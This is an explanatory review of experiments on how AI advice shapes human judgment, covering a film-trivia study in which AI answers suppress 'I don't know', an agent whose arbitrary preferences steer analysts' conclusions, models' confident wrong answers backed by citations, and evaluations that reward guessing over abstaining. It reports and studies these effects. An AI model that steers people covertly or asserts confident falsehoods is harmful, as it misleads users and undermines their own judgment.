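In the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, 50 analysts had to estimate how much an advice program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend expanding or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices they faced, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. The analysts mostly adopted the preferences that had been randomly assigned to an AI agent.

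An agent that favored an option made the analysts 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than an agent that favored the alternative. Its preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which could be chance (p = .069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could apparently influence the conclusion through a series of technical choices, without arguing for the conclusion itself. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study.

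According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the typical analysis took 65 minutes instead of 90. As in Skitka's flights, people did better work overall with a machine, though they tended to adopt its mistakes or arbitrary preferences. The same report says that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

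This is not automation bias in the usual sense, because following the agent was not an error. It resembles the film study in that analysts also had a way to say "I don't know". An analyst who can't tell which of two methods is better could say so and report both results. None of the four effects that Herdağdelen and colleagues registered measures how often analysts did this.

### What is peculiar to film trivia?

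Wrong advice did harm in all the experiments that had right answers:

| Experiment | What people could check the advice against | With bad advice | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film study, Study 2 without stakes | Their memory of the film | 10.0% correct | 27.6% without AI |
| Skitka, the 12 events where the aid failed | Gauges and a map | about 47% correct | about 99% without the aid |
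| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Their own arithmetic | 31.5% correct | 45.8% without the chatbot |
| Jabbour and colleagues | The patient's case | 11.3 points less accurate | The clinicians' unaided accuracy |
| Qazi and colleagues | The patient's case | Score of 73.3% | 84.9% with accurate advice |

(The percentages for Skitka are our calculation.)

The sizes of the effects can't be compared across studies, because the tasks differ and the machines were wrong at different rates. But clinicians reading a case file also lose correct answers, so the loss in the film study is unlikely to be just a quirk of obscure questions. The rise in confidence has less support. It appears in the film study and in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but the studies of doctors, as Bihorac describes them, were about the quality of the diagnosis.

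Of the study's findings, the disappearance of "I don't know" has the least support from other experiments, and it may depend on the use of trivia questions. People asked about a turtle in an Italian cartoon often know that they don't know the answer, and they can admit it without embarrassment or consequence. Skitka's students could read a gauge, and Shaw and Nave's participants usually had an answer that felt right, so neither group had much reason to abstain.

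Instead of leaving a diagnosis blank, doctors who are unsure order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see how the patient does. If AI advice affects them as it affected people in the film study, they will probably do these things less often after reading a confident suggestion, even when the suggestion is wrong. Researchers could detect this by counting the tests and second opinions doctors request, but not from a diagnostic score.

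## Would the drop persist with better AI, other questions or a clear warning?

A more accurate AI would probably have raised people's scores on the film questions instead of lowering them. It might still have stopped people from saying "I don't know", but Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested this.

### What stronger models answered

On July 9, 2026, the researchers put their six questions to three commercial models. By the researchers' own list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three (our count):

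| Question | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal on the pirate ship | Sea monster or dragon | Dragon | It varies (not on the list) |
| Agatha's hairstyle | Milkmaid braids | Crown braid | Milkmaid braids |
| *Beckham* uniform | Red with white | Red and white | White and red |
| Monica's vehicle | A scooter (wrong) | No car of her own (wrong) | A Toyota Auris (wrong) |
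| Turtle in *Momo* | Green | Green | Purple shell (wrong) |
| Asenath's pet | A cat | A cat | A cat |

Claude's score is arguably too low. On the pirate ship question, it said the artist changed the figurehead from book to book and cited the official Asterix site, which may be the best of the three answers. On Monica's car, anyone who shortened its "Toyota Auris" to "a Toyota" would have earned the point. The researchers published only one reply per model for each question, so another attempt might score differently. Several replies cite websites, so some of the models' success may come from searching the web rather than from knowing more about films.

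People who copied every reply would have been right 83% of the time with ChatGPT or Gemini and 50% with Claude, compared with 27.5% for people who had neither AI nor stakes. If they had copied 80% of the replies and matched the no-AI group on the other questions, they would have scored about 72% with ChatGPT or Gemini and 46% with Claude (our calculation). The loss of accuracy in the film study therefore depends on its use of a weak model.

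"I don't know" would probably have become rare anyway. Participants got no feedback, and a confident reply about a cat looks much like one about a monkey. If anything, people who remembered the films would have trusted the AI more on the other questions after seeing it agree with them.

But people don't always follow good advice so readily. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice (our calculation), and more elaborate displays didn't help them tell the two apart. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT on quiz problems, found that students ignored a correct suggestion and then got the answer wrong in about 15% of attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion in less than 5%. These figures are hard to compare without knowing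 how often ChatGPT was wrong, because students could follow an incorrect suggestion only when ChatGPT gave one.

### Would fewer abstentions then be a loss?

Suppose people without AI abstain on 36 of every 100 questions, as they did on average in four of the film experiments. If they answered all 36 with an AI that is right five times out of six, they would get 30 right and 6 wrong. By our calculation, they would gain $2.40 under the study's payment rule, but lose $2.40 if a mistake cost nine times as much as a correct answer earned. So a fall in abstention that helps in a pub quiz could be harmful when people are making decisions about medication.

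Even the first result is optimistic, because it depends on the assumption that the AI does as well on the questions people would have skipped as on the others. People may skip the most obscure questions most often, and AI may be least accurate on those too. All three commercial models gave a wrong answer to the question about Monica's vehicle, and none responded with "I don't know".

Checking whether people still say "I don't know" when the AI is wrong would be a better test than measuring the overall abstention rate. A stronger model could make it harder for people to say so. For example, Claude cited an online database of cars in films to support its answer about the Toyota Auris. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes research suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they do little to support the answer.

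Relying on accurate AI may have another downside that a quiz score doesn't measure. Maes, a researcher quoted by MIT News, warns that people who delegate their thinking won't get better at that kind of problem-solving. This matters much more for a student learning to write a proof than for someone looking up the color of a cartoon turtle.

### Would any ready-made answer have the same effect?

Nobody in the film study saw the same text from another person, a search engine or an unnamed source, so we can't tell from the results whether the drop depended on the advice coming from AI. Perhaps people would have stopped saying "I don't know" just as readily if a note had read "a previous participant answered: monkey".

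Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, tested whether the adviser's label matters. He had 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The students gave a probability for each option, saw advice generated by a GPT model, and could then revise their probabilities. Zhang randomly labelled the advice as coming from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert".

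The label made no significant difference to how much weight students gave the advice. When the advice came without a written justification, they gave the "expert" 2.7 percentage points less weight than the "AI chatbot", with a margin of error of about 12 points (our calculation). A very large difference is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The study is from April 2023, when chatbots were new to many people. Students who had used ChatGPT before gave more weight to advice labeled as a chatbot's, so the label may matter more now.

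Zhang's students deferred much less than the film participants. When advice came from the "AI chatbot" without a justification, they gave it an average weight of about a third, the usual figure for advice from people. For example, a student who gave an option a 25% chance would raise it to 50% after the AI recommended it. The students would have scored better if they had trusted the advice more.

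Several differences between the studies could explain this. Zhang's students committed to their own probabilities before seeing any advice, learned the correct answer after every question, and could win prizes for accurate probabilities. They could also express doubt by spreading their probabilities across the options, whereas the film participants had to answer or abstain.

Researchers could test what AI adds by showing everyone the sentence "Asenath has a small pet monkey" and varying only its stated source. If an anonymous note reduced abstention as much as the AI did, the drop would be explained by people having an answer to copy. Researchers could also show people a search page with several conflicting answers, to test Marcoccia and colleagues' suggestion that a chatbot's single answer is riskier.

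### Six questions about films

Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why their result should be limited to films. They argue that the effect depends on having a fluent answer available, so it should appear wherever an AI readily gives confident replies. They add that it held for both well-known and obscure films.

The paper's tables give only averages across the six questions, but these offer some support. In Study 4, people who had AI advice and nothing at stake answered "I don't know" to 1.2% of questions. Even if all of those answers had been to the same question, the rate for that question would have been only about 7% (our calculation). So "I don't know" was rare on all six questions in this group.

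The averages don't show that abstaining was common on all six questions without AI. The no-AI group's rate of 34.5% could mean that about a third of people abstained on each question, or that 69% abstained on three questions and nobody abstained on the other three. The researchers' public data should settle this.

Even a drop on all six questions would be weak evidence about other subjects, because every question asks about a visual detail in a film. The study's margins of error describe how much the results might vary with new participants, not with new questions. The argument that subject matter is irrelevant also assumes that fluency and availability cause the drop, which the experiments didn't establish.

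People's view of their own expertise may matter too. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make a series of personal finance decisions, choosing an option before they saw the AI's advice. At the end, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. When the AI had advised on every decision, people who considered themselves financial experts switched to its recommendation 38% of the time, compared with 73% for everyone else. Few people consider themselves experts on Asenath's pet, so the film quiz may show how people behave when they have almost no opinion of their own.

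The film participants were also online workers with no personal stake in the answers. Someone asking about a lump in their neck has more reason to doubt the AI's reply, but also more reason to want an answer.

Putting an "ask the AI" option beside every question may itself have encouraged participants to use it, since they could reasonably assume that it worked or that they were supposed to use it. Study 4 removed the button but showed an answer automatically, which could look like an even stronger endorsement. People may be more skeptical of a chatbot they have chosen themselves.

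No independent team appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. Studies 1b to 4 reproduced the main result with new participants, but the same researchers ran them with the same six questions. The materials are public, so another team could rerun the experiment with new questions on geography or medicine.

### An AI that admits doubt

One possible remedy is for the AI to express uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. They then selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, with uncertain wording when that confidence was low. With these explanations, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely for all three models tested. People also got better at telling right answers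 from wrong ones.

This works only if the model's internal confidence is a useful guide to whether its answer is correct. A model that assigns a 95% probability to Asenath having a monkey would still answer confidently, even if that were wrong.

The way an AI displays uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several kinds of display in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more. Giving one uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on the relationships stated in the answer also lowered their confidence, but it made them less likely to click links or search the web, apparently because some people treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

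An AI could also decline to answer. In the film quiz, people would then have had nothing to copy, so many would presumably have gone back to guessing or writing "I don't know". But people dislike being refused. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States rate an AI's responses to 18 questions. Some responses were true, some were false, and in four of the five groups some were refusals.

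People recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but they were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated unexplained refusals at about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as "I found conflicting information", raised the rating to 1.9 when the AI refused to answer two of the 18 questions, but made no significant difference when it refused four.

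Refusals didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate either. This could help with the film problem, since an AI that declined the question about Monica's car wouldn't seem more credible when it answered wrongly about the turtle. But it also means users don't reward an AI for being careful.

Wolczynski and colleagues found a different pattern when they told people in advance that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, though they actually withheld its advice on two decisions chosen at random. Self-rated experts later accepted 53% of its recommendations, up from 38% when the AI had always given advice. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase among experts would be harmful if the AI's remaining answers were wrong, as most would have been in the film study.

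Neither experiment let people say "I don't know" themselves. Nahar and colleagues' participants only rated responses, and Wolczynski and colleagues' participants had to choose an option. So it is still unclear whether an AI that admits ignorance encourages people to admit theirs.

### Why models rarely decline

Common tests of AI models reward guessing. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* article that makes this argument, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations" by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang. Hallucinations are false statements that a model makes up.

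Suppose two models are asked 100 questions, and each has a 20% chance of answering any one correctly. One guesses every time and gets about 20 right, while the other always says "I don't know" and gets none. A test that counts only correct answers ranks the guesser higher, despite its roughly 80 false statements. If the test also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score about −60 and the cautious model 0.

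Training can create the same problem. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, point out that a chatbot gets the same training score for "I don't know" as for incorrect information. Rewarding only correct answers therefore gives the model no incentive to say "I don't know."

Better scoring wouldn't remove the tradeoff between false answers and unnecessary refusals. Nahar and colleagues describe a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 made the fewest false statements when it answered, but refused about 57% of the questions that had answers. Their own results suggest another obstacle, which is that models will learn to guess if companies train them on users' ratings and users prefer a false answer to a refusal.

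### Warnings and AI literacy

A warning about AI can make people reject good advice along with bad, though it seems easier than retraining the models. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high school students eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while the other 17 read only a general introduction.

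| | General introduction | Literacy text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong suggestions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected its correct suggestions | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in accepting wrong suggestions to a 13-point rise (our calculation). The increase in rejecting correct suggestions was statistically significant.

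This side effect would be harmful with a good AI. If the text had the same effects on people using a model that is right five times out of six, then for every 100 suggestions they would reject about 15 more correct ones and only about one more wrong one (our calculation).

Other studies of warnings have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru describe earlier experiments in which short texts or reminders to verify the AI's output reduced over-reliance. But Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found that urging people to be skeptical of an AI's advice on classifying images did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, their German research group. The AI's advice in that study became less accurate as the experiment went on.

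A more specific warning might work better. Reading that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help people decide whether to believe the reply about the monkey. If the warning were "This AI gets most of these film questions wrong", they would know that even a weak guess may be better than the AI's answer. Such a warning would also test whether misplaced trust explains the original result. If it does, people who see the warning should say "I don't know" more often.

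Practice may help more than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how chatbots work and fail, then practiced judging replies and improving their questions. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. For half of the problems, the researchers gave them a suggested question that left out important information.

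Pupils who had attended the workshop used these poor questions 52% of the time, compared with 67% for other pupils. When they used one, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored modestly higher on the problems.

These results come from 116 pupils, and the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individuals at random. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the later session. Some of the difference may therefore reflect which pupils were in each group.

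Capraro is particularly worried about young people. He told The Next Web that children are growing up with AI before they have developed critical thinking skills. The film study included no children, so it can't show whether they are more likely than adults to give up saying "I don't know". The French workshop suggests that teenagers can learn to question a chatbot more, at least for a couple of days. It didn't teach them to check facts elsewhere or to decide when not to use AI, and Clerc and colleagues didn't measure whether it made them more willing to admit they didn't know an answer.
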